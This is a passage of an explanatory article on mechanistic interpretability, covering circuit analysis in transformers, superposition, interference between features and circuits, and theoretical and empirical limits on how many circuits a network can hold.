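# Blurred circuit boundaries and interference between circuits in transformers

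## Circuits, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, step by step, how a neural network turns its input into its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as reverse engineering, ideally producing something as explicit as pseudocode. Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It usually explains them in terms of circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's computation that researchers claim produce particular behaviours. The word comes from electronics, where each part has its own job and one can see where a circuit stops. Transformers are rarely divided so clearly, because the same parts serve many behaviours and activity from one computation interferes with others.

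### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and every layer then adds to it in two steps:

x → x + Σ h(x), summed over the layer's attention heads

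x → x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits. Circuit research took this additive description from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

An attention head moves information between positions. Its QK matrix determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and its OV matrix determines what the head copies from them into the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in the field often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head works in a subspace with only a twelfth as many dimensions as the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs of many neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each input, and maps the results back into the stream.

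Because layers only add, whatever one component writes stays available to all later ones. If an early component writes along a direction w and a later one reads along a direction r, the strength of the direct link between them is the dot product r·w, ignoring a rescaling step before each read. This holds even with several layers in between. Researchers call this product, or the matrix that collects many of them, a virtual weight. In a graph with components as nodes and these links as edges, almost every node connects to every later node. A circuit is a small part of that dense graph, and researchers have to choose its boundaries.

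### Circuits and their tests

Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. Different prompts or a stricter scoring rule could explain the gap.

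Wang and colleagues relied mainly on two kinds of intervention to trace the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. These include heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other name to the output.

The simpler method is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with something uninformative. Zero is a poor replacement because later parts may rely on the average activation as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used average activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head carries but keeps the information that it carries a name. Averaging over the IOI sentences would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that repetition.

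Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If replacing a head's output in the Mary-and-John run with its output from a sentence about three other people lowers the logit difference, the head was carrying information the task requires. The effects of a plain patch spread through everything downstream, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a narrower version that changes what one chosen part of the model receives from the head without letting the change affect other heads. They started at the logits, found the heads that affect them directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, working backwards through the model.

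To test whether a candidate circuit C is faithful to the full model M, researchers ablate everything outside C and measure the average logit difference, F(C). The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference. For the IOI circuit, F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. For example, if a model has two separate chains of parts that can each produce the right answer, a circuit containing only one chain would be perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. For every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing it from the whole model, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. If K is the one chain the analyst found, removing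 it leaves the circuit empty, but the model still answers correctly through the other chain. The minimality criterion is meant to detect the opposite mistake, including parts that contribute nothing. For each part v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which also removing v makes a real difference, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The IOI circuit passed some of these tests. Every part affected the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, and removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, revealed no serious incompleteness. But there are far too many sets to test them all, and when Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to look for bad ones, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, which left out the reserve heads and the heads that push against the right answer, was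 more faithful (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46) but did worse on the ordinary completeness checks. The experiments also left the MLP blocks running as normal. Ablating every MLP block after the first destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone.

All three criteria compare logit differences on IOI sentences, so they don't measure whether a part is used only for this behaviour. A head could meet all three and also serve many unrelated tasks. How likely that is depends on how the network stores information.

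### Features and superposition

Circuits can also have features as their nodes, which are finer units than heads. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but Bereska and Gavves say features are units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In practice, researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the activation vector as a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

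A feature often doesn't have a neuron to itself. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it takes part in several unrelated functions. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a simple case to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and an analyst can undo the rotation without losing anything. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove superposition. Superposition requires that the directions overlap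 and that a single decoder can still read the features back to a stated accuracy.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce it. Their model takes a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a smaller vector h = Wx with m dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back:

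x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, and b is a list of constants, the biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. Written out for a single feature, the formula becomes

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features whose directions are not orthogonal to feature i's. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between x and x′, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

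With 20 features and five dimensions, the model without a ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with a ReLU did the same when the features were dense. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the ReLU model began to store more than five, first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in other arrangements.

Sparsity matters because it makes harmful interference rare. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features active at once, and when S is close to 1, inputs with at most one active feature account for nearly all of it. When one feature is active, interference can only cause false readings of absent features. The ReLU removes negative readings, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones. The remaining damage occurs only when at least two features are active together.

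Shi and colleagues analyze the case of two features that share a single dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently, and the network stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU takes h as input and the other takes −h. Both outputs are correct unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both outputs are zero. The total expected error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and treating the other as zero gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The nonlinearity is essential, because the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

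### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the model with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. If each direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309. Arrows two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809.

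Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Its reading is 1, but its neighbours, features 2 and 5, each read 0.309 although they are absent, and features 3 and 4 read −0.809. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The bias also reduces feature 1's reading to 0.691. The network can correct this with arrows about 20% longer and a bias of −0.447, which return exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. Elhage and colleagues report the same sort of compensation in the trained pentagons.

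Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Each gets 1 from itself and −0.809 from the other, for a total of 0.191. Feature 2 is inactive, but it lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618. The bias then reduces features 1 and 3 to zero and leaves feature 2 at 0.309.

| Feature | Only 1 active: reading | After bias and ReLU | 1 and 3 active: reading | After bias and ReLU | 1 and 2 active: reading | After bias and ReLU |
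|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 | 1.309 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 1.309 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

The sum of arrows 1 and 3 has length 0.618 and points exactly along direction 2, so the hidden vector is identical to the one that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.618. No decoder or other downstream computation, however sophisticated, can distinguish the two cases using this vector.

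A better arrangement of the arrows would not remove the problem. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap of d unit arrows in m dimensions, when each pair is counted twice. For five arrows in two dimensions, this bound is 7.5, which the pentagon attains.

The arrangement works because collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and about 2% contain more than one. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain more than one, and the pentagon would be a poor code.

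### When overlap does damage

The last two columns of the table show that overlapping features can still be recovered exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each raises the other by 0.309, and the bias subtracts exactly that much. Both come out at 1.000, which is better than when either is active alone. Yet in the same pentagon, with the same directions and bias, another pair of features cancel each other out. The harm to the network therefore depends on which features occur together as well as on their dot products.

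Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this into a formula. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where ρ is the overlap (the dot product of the two unit directions), π is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two directions can overlap heavily and contribute nothing if their features never meet. Equally, a frequent faint interaction can have the same average as a rare violent one, so the separate factors are worth keeping.

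For the pentagon, π is 0.05² = 0.0025 if the features are independent, and M is 0.25 if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interaction is then about +0.0002 between neighbours and about −0.0005 between features two steps apart. If two neighbours always occurred together, π would be 0.05 and their interaction would be 20 times as large, even though the arrows had not moved.

Costa and Tolooshams tested the idea on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Theirs had 16,384 directions, with 40 active on any input, and rebuilt activations from the eighth layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M. In the most constrained designs, the total squared overlap between directions rose during training while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training had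 pushed apart the directions that are active together and let the others overlap. This is good evidence that a purely geometric measure can be misleading about interference, but it concerns the autoencoder's dictionary, which may not match the features the language model uses. Costa and Tolooshams also call an interaction constructive whenever I is positive, which does not mean the interaction is useful.

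In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that overlap can help. They kept the form of the 2022 toy model but replaced its random inputs with real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a chunk of Wikipedia, and the network had to compress that list and reconstruct it. Some words tend to occur together in real text, such as "Christmas" and "December". The trained network gave these two words overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped it recover the other. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which kept the network from wrongly reporting that word.

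The network could hardly restore "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real contexts, where overlap with the surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar contexts appeared without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias filtered out the false reading.

Common training recipes favour such solutions because they penalise large weights. Suppose there are d features but the data vary in only m independent ways. For a linear network, Prieto and colleagues show that the interference on feature i is then (1 − |Wᵢ|²) xᵢ. The signal is |Wᵢ|² xᵢ, so the two add up to exactly xᵢ. The squares of the weights sum to m, compared with roughly d for the filtering solution. In the experiments, the grouping of related words grew stronger under a penalty on large weights.

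In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found a hint of this in toy models, which kept correlated features perpendicular where there was room and otherwise placed them side by side. But Prieto and colleagues also worked with small autoencoders and lists of words, not language models, so the similarity to structures in real models (clusters of related features, months arranged in a circle) is only suggestive. If the finding does carry over, it will be hard to say where one feature ends and another begins. An analyst who removed December's contribution to "Christmas" as contamination would remove part of how the network represents "Christmas".

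### Directions, neurons and weights

Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other on inputs where they are active together.

Computations can also share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a second toy model to compute the absolute value of each of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. Computing each value separately would take 200 neurons, two per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were sparse, the network packed several computations into the same neurons and approximated the absolute values well enough to be useful. In one asymmetric arrangement, a neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its output on to A with weight ½ and to B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, and it delivers the correct 1 to A but an incorrect 4 to B. If B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, and it delivers the correct 1 to B and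 a small error of ¼ to A. A second neuron then pushes B's output down whenever A is active, and the final ReLU removes what is left. Here one computation depends on another neuron to correct its errors, which never happens when a network only stores features. The limits on computing this way are also stricter than the limits on storage.

Finally, connections share weights. In the pentagon, the entry of WᵀW that links feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.309 whether or not either feature occurs. This virtual weight exists because five arrows had to fit into a plane. The same happens between distant layers of a transformer, where many parts write to one narrow stream and many others read from it. Some of the resulting connections carry out a behaviour, while others, called interference weights, are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. A list of the weights does not show which are which.

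## How many circuits one network can hold

A network can store far more features than it can compute with. Suppose N features have random directions of length 1 in n dimensions, and k of them are active at strength 1. Each active feature adds a random dot product of about 1/√n to every other feature's reading, so a reading has noise of about √(k/n). If the noise is roughly normal, the largest of N such errors is about √(2 ln N) times that size. If N is below about e^(n/(8k)), the largest error stays below one half, and a threshold can separate present features from absent ones. With 1,000 dimensions and four active features, this limit is more than ten trillion features.

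Computing with these features is harder for two reasons. The weights must specify which features each computation combines, and they can hold only a limited amount of information. The results must also contain little enough noise for the next layer to use them, even though that layer adds more.

### Many ANDs in few neurons

The simplest case is the logical AND of two features that are either 0 or 1. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Computing every pairwise AND of m features this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

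Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer neurons when inputs are sparse, with at most s features active at once. Each neuron connects to a random selection of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both feature 1 and feature 2 approximates the AND of those features. If both are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is present, a neuron stays at zero unless it also connects to another active feature, and few do. Hänni and colleagues require this estimate to be within a fixed error ε on every permitted input, which is stricter than requiring a small average error.

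When each input feature has its own input line, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. When the input features are in superposition, the abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithms, while the theorem for a single layer gives about √m. A rough noise estimate leads to the larger figure. In a layer of d neurons, each neuron connects to about m/√d features, and each feature's reading has an error of about 1/√d. These errors have random signs, so they add up to about √(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

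Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights represents all the pairwise ANDs in this sense. Being able to read "feature 1 and feature 2" from a layer is therefore little evidence that the model computes this AND for any purpose, or that the AND belongs to a circuit.

Errors become a problem when one such layer feeds another, because they can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues' solution is to insert an error-correction layer after every computing layer. It reads each feature, writes +1 or −1 for it to a random set of neurons, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A staircase made of ReLUs does the rounding. A single step of it is

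3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

which is exactly 0 for x below 1/3 and exactly 1 for x above 2/3. Errors smaller than a third disappear. Larger errors survive, and so do some collisions, where three or more active features write to the same neuron and their sum falls outside the staircase.

The noise at each neuron follows the same estimate as before, so the correction works for up to about d^1.5 features. With this correction, a network about m^(2/3) × s² neurons wide and 2L layers deep can run almost any logical circuit m gates wide and L layers deep, provided that no more than s of the circuit's values are 1 at any stage. Half of the network's layers only remove noise. The method also requires the values to be 0 or 1, since a continuous quantity has no nearest correct value to round to.

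### The limit set by the weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that no design can do much better than a quadratic number of computed features. They consider a single architecture whose weights determine which of K different tasks it performs. For almost all of the tasks, the weights must contain at least log₂ K bits, since otherwise they would be an impossibly short code for the tasks.

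Suppose the tasks each compute m′ ANDs and differ only in output order. There are m′! possible orders, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′ log m′ and is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 outputs. Allowing the network to fail on a fixed fraction of the inputs, below one half, does not change the growth rate. Adler and Shavit show this by choosing tasks that differ on so many inputs that one can still identify the intended task from a faulty network.

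If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ weights to compute m′ features. A network with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer has on the order of n² weights, so n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Such a network can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This limit holds for any activation function and any way of storing features.

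The proven minimum assumes that the order of the outputs matters. If any order will do and the network may make some errors, the minimum falls to a constant multiple of m′ bits. This removes the logarithm from the limit, which remains quadratic.

The bound is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' result, in which m^(2/3) neurons represent about m²/2 ANDs, on the order of the cube of the number of neurons. Computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't need to encode which pairs to compute. The averages that read out the individual ANDs are also outside the network. A later layer that used a particular selection of these ANDs would need weights to pick them out, and the bound would apply to those weights.

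Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit, using on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, it assigns each AND a random set of neurons, which receive both inputs and have a bias of −1. These sets overlap, which creates noise that a further step removes by averaging and thresholding. Inputs that take part in many ANDs are handled differently. The result is exact and can feed another layer of the same kind, but the basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v × 2^v × log m, which is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs.

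### Putting whole circuits into one network

Useful circuits are larger than a single AND gate and usually span several layers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the mathematics from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. Its construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream and several copies of each of its neurons. Apollo calculated that if k small networks are active at a time, T small networks with p parameters each fit into a large network with about kTp parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

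The estimate of the noise in one layer was right, but the calculation over several layers was wrong. With this embedding, the noise grows from layer to layer until it overwhelms the signal. Apollo Research added a correction in 2025. The conclusion that capacity depends on the number of parameters still holds, but only with a different embedding.

The repaired version leaves out attention and the residual stream. It has T small circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer, and one large MLP with D neurons per layer. D is larger than d but smaller than Td, so the circuits cannot all have neurons of their own. At each layer, circuit t updates its activations a, and the large network updates its activations A:

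aₜ → ReLU(wₜ aₜ)

A → ReLU(W A)

The problem is to choose W so that the large network runs all the small circuits. The construction assumes that only z circuits are active on any input, with z much smaller than D/d. It also assumes that an inactive circuit has activations of exactly zero, that a little noise in its input produces no output, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

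The D neurons of each layer form d blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Within its block, each circuit neuron gets S copies, and any two circuits share at most one. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and S = 6, each block has 250 neurons, and each circuit uses six of them.

For each circuit t, an embedding matrix Eₜ copies the circuit's d values to the right neurons. An unembedding matrix Uₜ, which is Eₜ transposed and divided by S, averages the copies to recover the values. If circuit t were alone in the network, the recovery would be exact, because all copies of a value would be identical.

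Ideally, the next layer of the large network would be ReLU(Σ Eₜ wₜ aₜ), with every circuit's correct output copied to its own neurons. The true aₜ is not available, but UₜA is an approximate reading of it. Substituting this reading gives the weights:

W = Σ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ, summed over all T circuits

Here Uₜ belongs to the previous layer and Eₜ to the new one. From right to left, each term reads a circuit's values, applies that circuit's weights and copies the results into the new layer. Each circuit uses a different set of neurons in each layer, so that two circuits that share a neuron in one layer do not keep interfering with each other in later layers.

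The first layer is an exception because the designer can place the inputs wherever they are needed. The circuits' first multiplications therefore happen outside the large network, and W is the identity matrix.

### Where the errors come from

Let εₜ be the difference between the reading of circuit t and its correct value. Some notation for the ReLUs helps to split this error into parts. For a given input, a ReLU either passes a neuron's value or blocks it, so G can stand for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Gₜ is the same matrix for the case where circuit t runs alone without noise. The error after a layer is then the sum of three terms:

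embedding overlap: Uₜ G Σ Eᵤ wᵤ aᵤ, summed over the circuits u other than t

propagation: Uₜ G Σ Eᵤ wᵤ εᵤ, summed over all circuits, with εᵤ from the previous layer

ReLU activation: Uₜ (G − Gₜ) Eₜ wₜ aₜ

Embedding overlap occurs when the correct outputs of other circuits leak into the reading of circuit t. Two circuits share a copy in a given block with probability S²d/D, and a shared copy adds the other circuit's value to the average at 1/S of its strength. The mean square overlap between two circuits is therefore (S²d/D) × (1/S²), or d/D. Only active circuits have an output to leak, so when z circuits are active, an inactive circuit receives z contributions. Their signs and sizes are unrelated, so their mean squares add, and the error is about √(zd/D) when signals have size 1. An active circuit receives only the z − 1 contributions from the other active circuits.

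The propagation error is potentially much worse, since it involves all T circuits. Turning a circuit off sets its activations to zero, but its weights are still part of W. If the activations read for an inactive circuit contain noise from the previous layer, those weights multiply the noise and write the result to neurons that other circuits use. Adding up these contributions from T circuits, with a mean-square overlap of d/D, multiplies the previous layer's error by √(Td/D). Superposition is meant to make Td larger than D, so this factor is above 1 and the noise would grow at every layer.

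The flat part of the ReLU prevents most of this growth. If only inactive circuits use a neuron, its input without noise is zero or negative, and by assumption a small disturbance doesn't turn it on. It outputs zero and passes nothing on. Noise can get through only at neurons that some active circuit is using, which have to be open to let the signal through. Inactive circuits therefore pass very little noise to each other, but they still pass it to active circuits. An active circuit receives

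√(Td/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

The first factor comes from the weights of all the inactive circuits. The second is the noise that the active circuits put into them.

The ReLU activation error occurs when interference turns on a neuron that should be off, or turns off one that should be on. For example, if a neuron's correct input is −0.1 and interference adds 0.3, the output is 0.2 instead of 0. If the correct input is 0.1 and interference subtracts 0.3, the output is 0 instead of 0.1. This error adds nothing to the estimate because a ReLU never makes the error larger than the interference at its input, which the first two terms already include in full.

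The largest error arises in two steps. Layer 1 puts overlap noise into the inactive circuits, and in layer 2 their weights send it back to the active ones. This error cannot appear in layer 1 because the circuits start from exact inputs. The table gives the leading terms, with values for one active circuit among 557, d = 4 and D = 1,000.

| Layer | Error in an inactive circuit | Value | Error in an active circuit | Value |
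|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | √(zd/D) | 0.06 | √((z − 1)d/D) | 0 |
| 2 | √(zd/D) | 0.06 | √(zTd²/D²) | 0.09 |
| 5 | √(zd/D) | 0.06 | √(4zTd²/D²) | 0.19 |

The ReLUs clear noise from inactive circuits at each layer, but noise in active circuits accumulates, and the squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers after the first. A toy model with only one computing layer doesn't accumulate noise this way, so it can learn solutions that would fail in a deeper network. Adding noise to its inputs is a simple way to imitate the missing layers.

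### The capacity formula

For the average error to be small, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1. A stricter requirement is that no active circuit fails on any permitted input. There are about T^z ways to choose which z circuits are active. If the errors are roughly normal, the worst of that many cases has a squared error larger than the typical one by a factor on the order of z log T. This contributes a second factor of z, and the greatest number of circuits is

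T ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithms

When z = 1, the condition means that the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network that contains them, since each small circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D². Adler and Shavit's quadratic limit follows from a similar counting argument. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of circuits it can run but squares the number of features it can store.

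The formula describes how capacity grows in very wide networks. It leaves out constant factors and depth, and assumes that the circuits are independent. Circuits that do similar things could share components, but their errors might add up systematically instead of partly cancelling.

### A test with rotations

A hand-coded network with 1,000 neurons per layer shows how much the ignored factors matter. Each of its small circuits has its own random angle and rotates a two-dimensional vector by that angle once per layer, for five rotations in all.

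A plain rotation would not satisfy the assumptions, because it turns a small noise vector into another noise vector of the same size. Each circuit therefore also has an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't. For each coordinate, the circuit computes

new x = ReLU(rotated x + 2α − 1) − α

If α = 1, this is ReLU(rotated x + 1) − 1, which returns the rotated coordinate unchanged, since no coordinate is below −1. If α = 0, the input to the ReLU is the rotated noise minus 1, so the output is zero unless the noise is very large. The indicator needs protection too, and gets it from a step made of two ReLUs:

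new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

Values below 0.25 become exactly 0, and values above 0.75 become exactly 1. With a single ReLU, such as ReLU(2α − 1), a small error in an active indicator would double at every layer. The vector and the indicator take two neurons each, so d = 4.

Coding the circuits exposed gaps in the theory. All the circuits process their indicators with the same weights, which violates the assumption that their weights are uncorrelated. The network embeds these shared weights separately, balanced so that interference between circuits averages to zero. Active circuits also must not amplify noise, or even a tiny error will eventually overwhelm a deep circuit.

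For one active circuit, the leading formula gives D²/d² = 1,000,000/16 = 62,500 circuits, but in practice it was already hard to fit about 2D/d, or 500. The main tests used 557 circuits, the most that the method of assigning neurons could place with six copies each. An error of 1 in the rotated vector is no better than guessing the average. The average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations with one active circuit, and for only three with two or three active circuits. The error was below 1 for all 557 circuits in only two rotations with one active circuit, and in only one rotation with two. With three active circuits, at least one circuit did no better than guessing at the first rotation.

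The formula omits two limits that explain much of the gap between 62,500 and 500. The first is how much noise the network can tolerate. At 62,500 circuits, Td²/D² equals 1, so after two layers the noise is as large as the signal. If the noise can be at most a tenth of the signal, its square, Td²/D², can be at most 0.01, which lowers T to 625. The second limit comes from the rule that two circuits share at most one copy. Each circuit with six copies in a block of 250 uses 15 of the block's 31,125 pairs of neurons, and no two circuits can use the same pair. That allows at most 2,075 circuits, however small the noise is.

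The predicted error in the table is only 0.19 at the fifth rotation with 557 circuits, but by then the measured average error with one active circuit had passed 1. The prediction assumes that neurons used only by inactive circuits stay off, while in the test many of them turned on.

### How a wrongly activated circuit spreads error

Suppose an active circuit shares a neuron with an inactive one in the blocks that hold the indicators. The inactive circuit's indicator should be 0, but one of its six copies carries the active circuit's signal, so the average is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is below 0.25, so the step would remove it if nothing else interfered. If two circuits are active and both share a neuron with the inactive one, the average can be 1/3, which is too large for the step to remove completely.

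Circuits interfere with each other even when only one is active. With 557 circuits, each neuron serves about 13 of them, and its input combines noise from all 13. When one circuit is active, a rough estimate of this noise for the indicator neurons in layer 2 is about 0.4. The threshold for turning on is 0.5, so a fair number of neurons turn on even though no active circuit uses them.

Once such a neuron is on, it no longer blocks noise, and it raises the indicators of the inactive circuits that share it. A higher indicator partly cancels the −1 that keeps a circuit's vector neurons off, so these can turn on too and write to still more circuits. This feedback makes the error grow faster than the theory predicts. In the tests, the error first appeared in the indicators of inactive circuits. At larger T or z, or deeper in the network, it also reached the indicators of active circuits, which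 should have had no error.

The construction worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. With d = 4 and D = 1,000, that means T below 250. But 1,000 neurons are enough to give each of 250 circuits its own four neurons, with no interference, so superposition offers no gain at this size within the reliable range. If the same threshold held for wider networks, a layer of 10,000 neurons could run 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as dedicated neurons would allow. The tests did not reach that size, so the quadratic advantage remains a prediction for much wider networks.

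A network might hold more circuits if it devoted more neurons to the indicators or used extra layers to clean up errors. Like Hänni and colleagues' correction layers, these layers could clean up an indicator but not a vector that can point in any direction, unless the circuit allows only certain angles. It might also help to store the indicators once at the start and copy them from layer to layer, which would stop false activations from building up. But the circuits to be used would then have to be selected at the outset, and in a language model that selection probably depends on what the earlier layers compute.

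### What this means for circuit boundaries

In this construction, W is a sum with exactly one term for each circuit, so every circuit has a definite boundary in the weights, but not in the neurons. Each circuit uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, and each of those neurons also serves about a dozen other circuits. A circuit uses the same six positions in all four blocks, so it shares neurons with the same set of about 75 other circuits in each block. Ablating its 24 neurons would slightly damage all of those other circuits.

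Any neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise, so a real network that computes in superposition over several layers would probably also confine each circuit to a small share of its neurons. Most neurons don't have to be off for this, because two active ReLUs can together produce a flat response that blocks noise as well as one inactive ReLU. The argument can therefore still apply to GPT-2, where about 20% of MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in the construction.

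Because independent circuits use so much of a network's capacity, it is also unclear how language models remember so many facts. Looking up a fact may take only a few steps, so errors have little time to accumulate. Many facts may also not need their own circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a network could use the same neurons for both and would not need to keep the two lookups separate. This is speculation, but if it is right, an analyst who looks for a separate circuit behind each fact will often find parts of one larger circuit.

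## Whether trained networks compute in superposition

Some weights can run many circuits on few neurons, but training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network did learn to share neurons, but a good score can be misleading. One widely discussed network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but its advantage turned out to come from something else.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

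Dan Braun and colleagues introduced this "compressed computation" model in 2025 to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Its input x is a list of 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E gives each feature a direction of length 1 in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and the network reads each feature's output along that feature's direction. The target output is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the MLP seems to need to add only the ReLU of each of the 100 features.

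The obvious strategy is to give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the rest. When an ignored feature is active, the expected squared error is

½ ∫ x² dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6

The other 50 features have no error, so the average loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained model reached a loss of about 0.06, spreading each feature over several neurons and treating all 100 similarly. Braun and colleagues still did not call this "computation in superposition", because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

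### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, with dot products typically about 0.03 in size. If the rows of W_E are the feature directions, reading the features back from the stream gives W_E W_Eᵀ x, which is slightly different from x. The MLP has to make up the difference:

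x + ReLU(x) − W_E W_Eᵀ x = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

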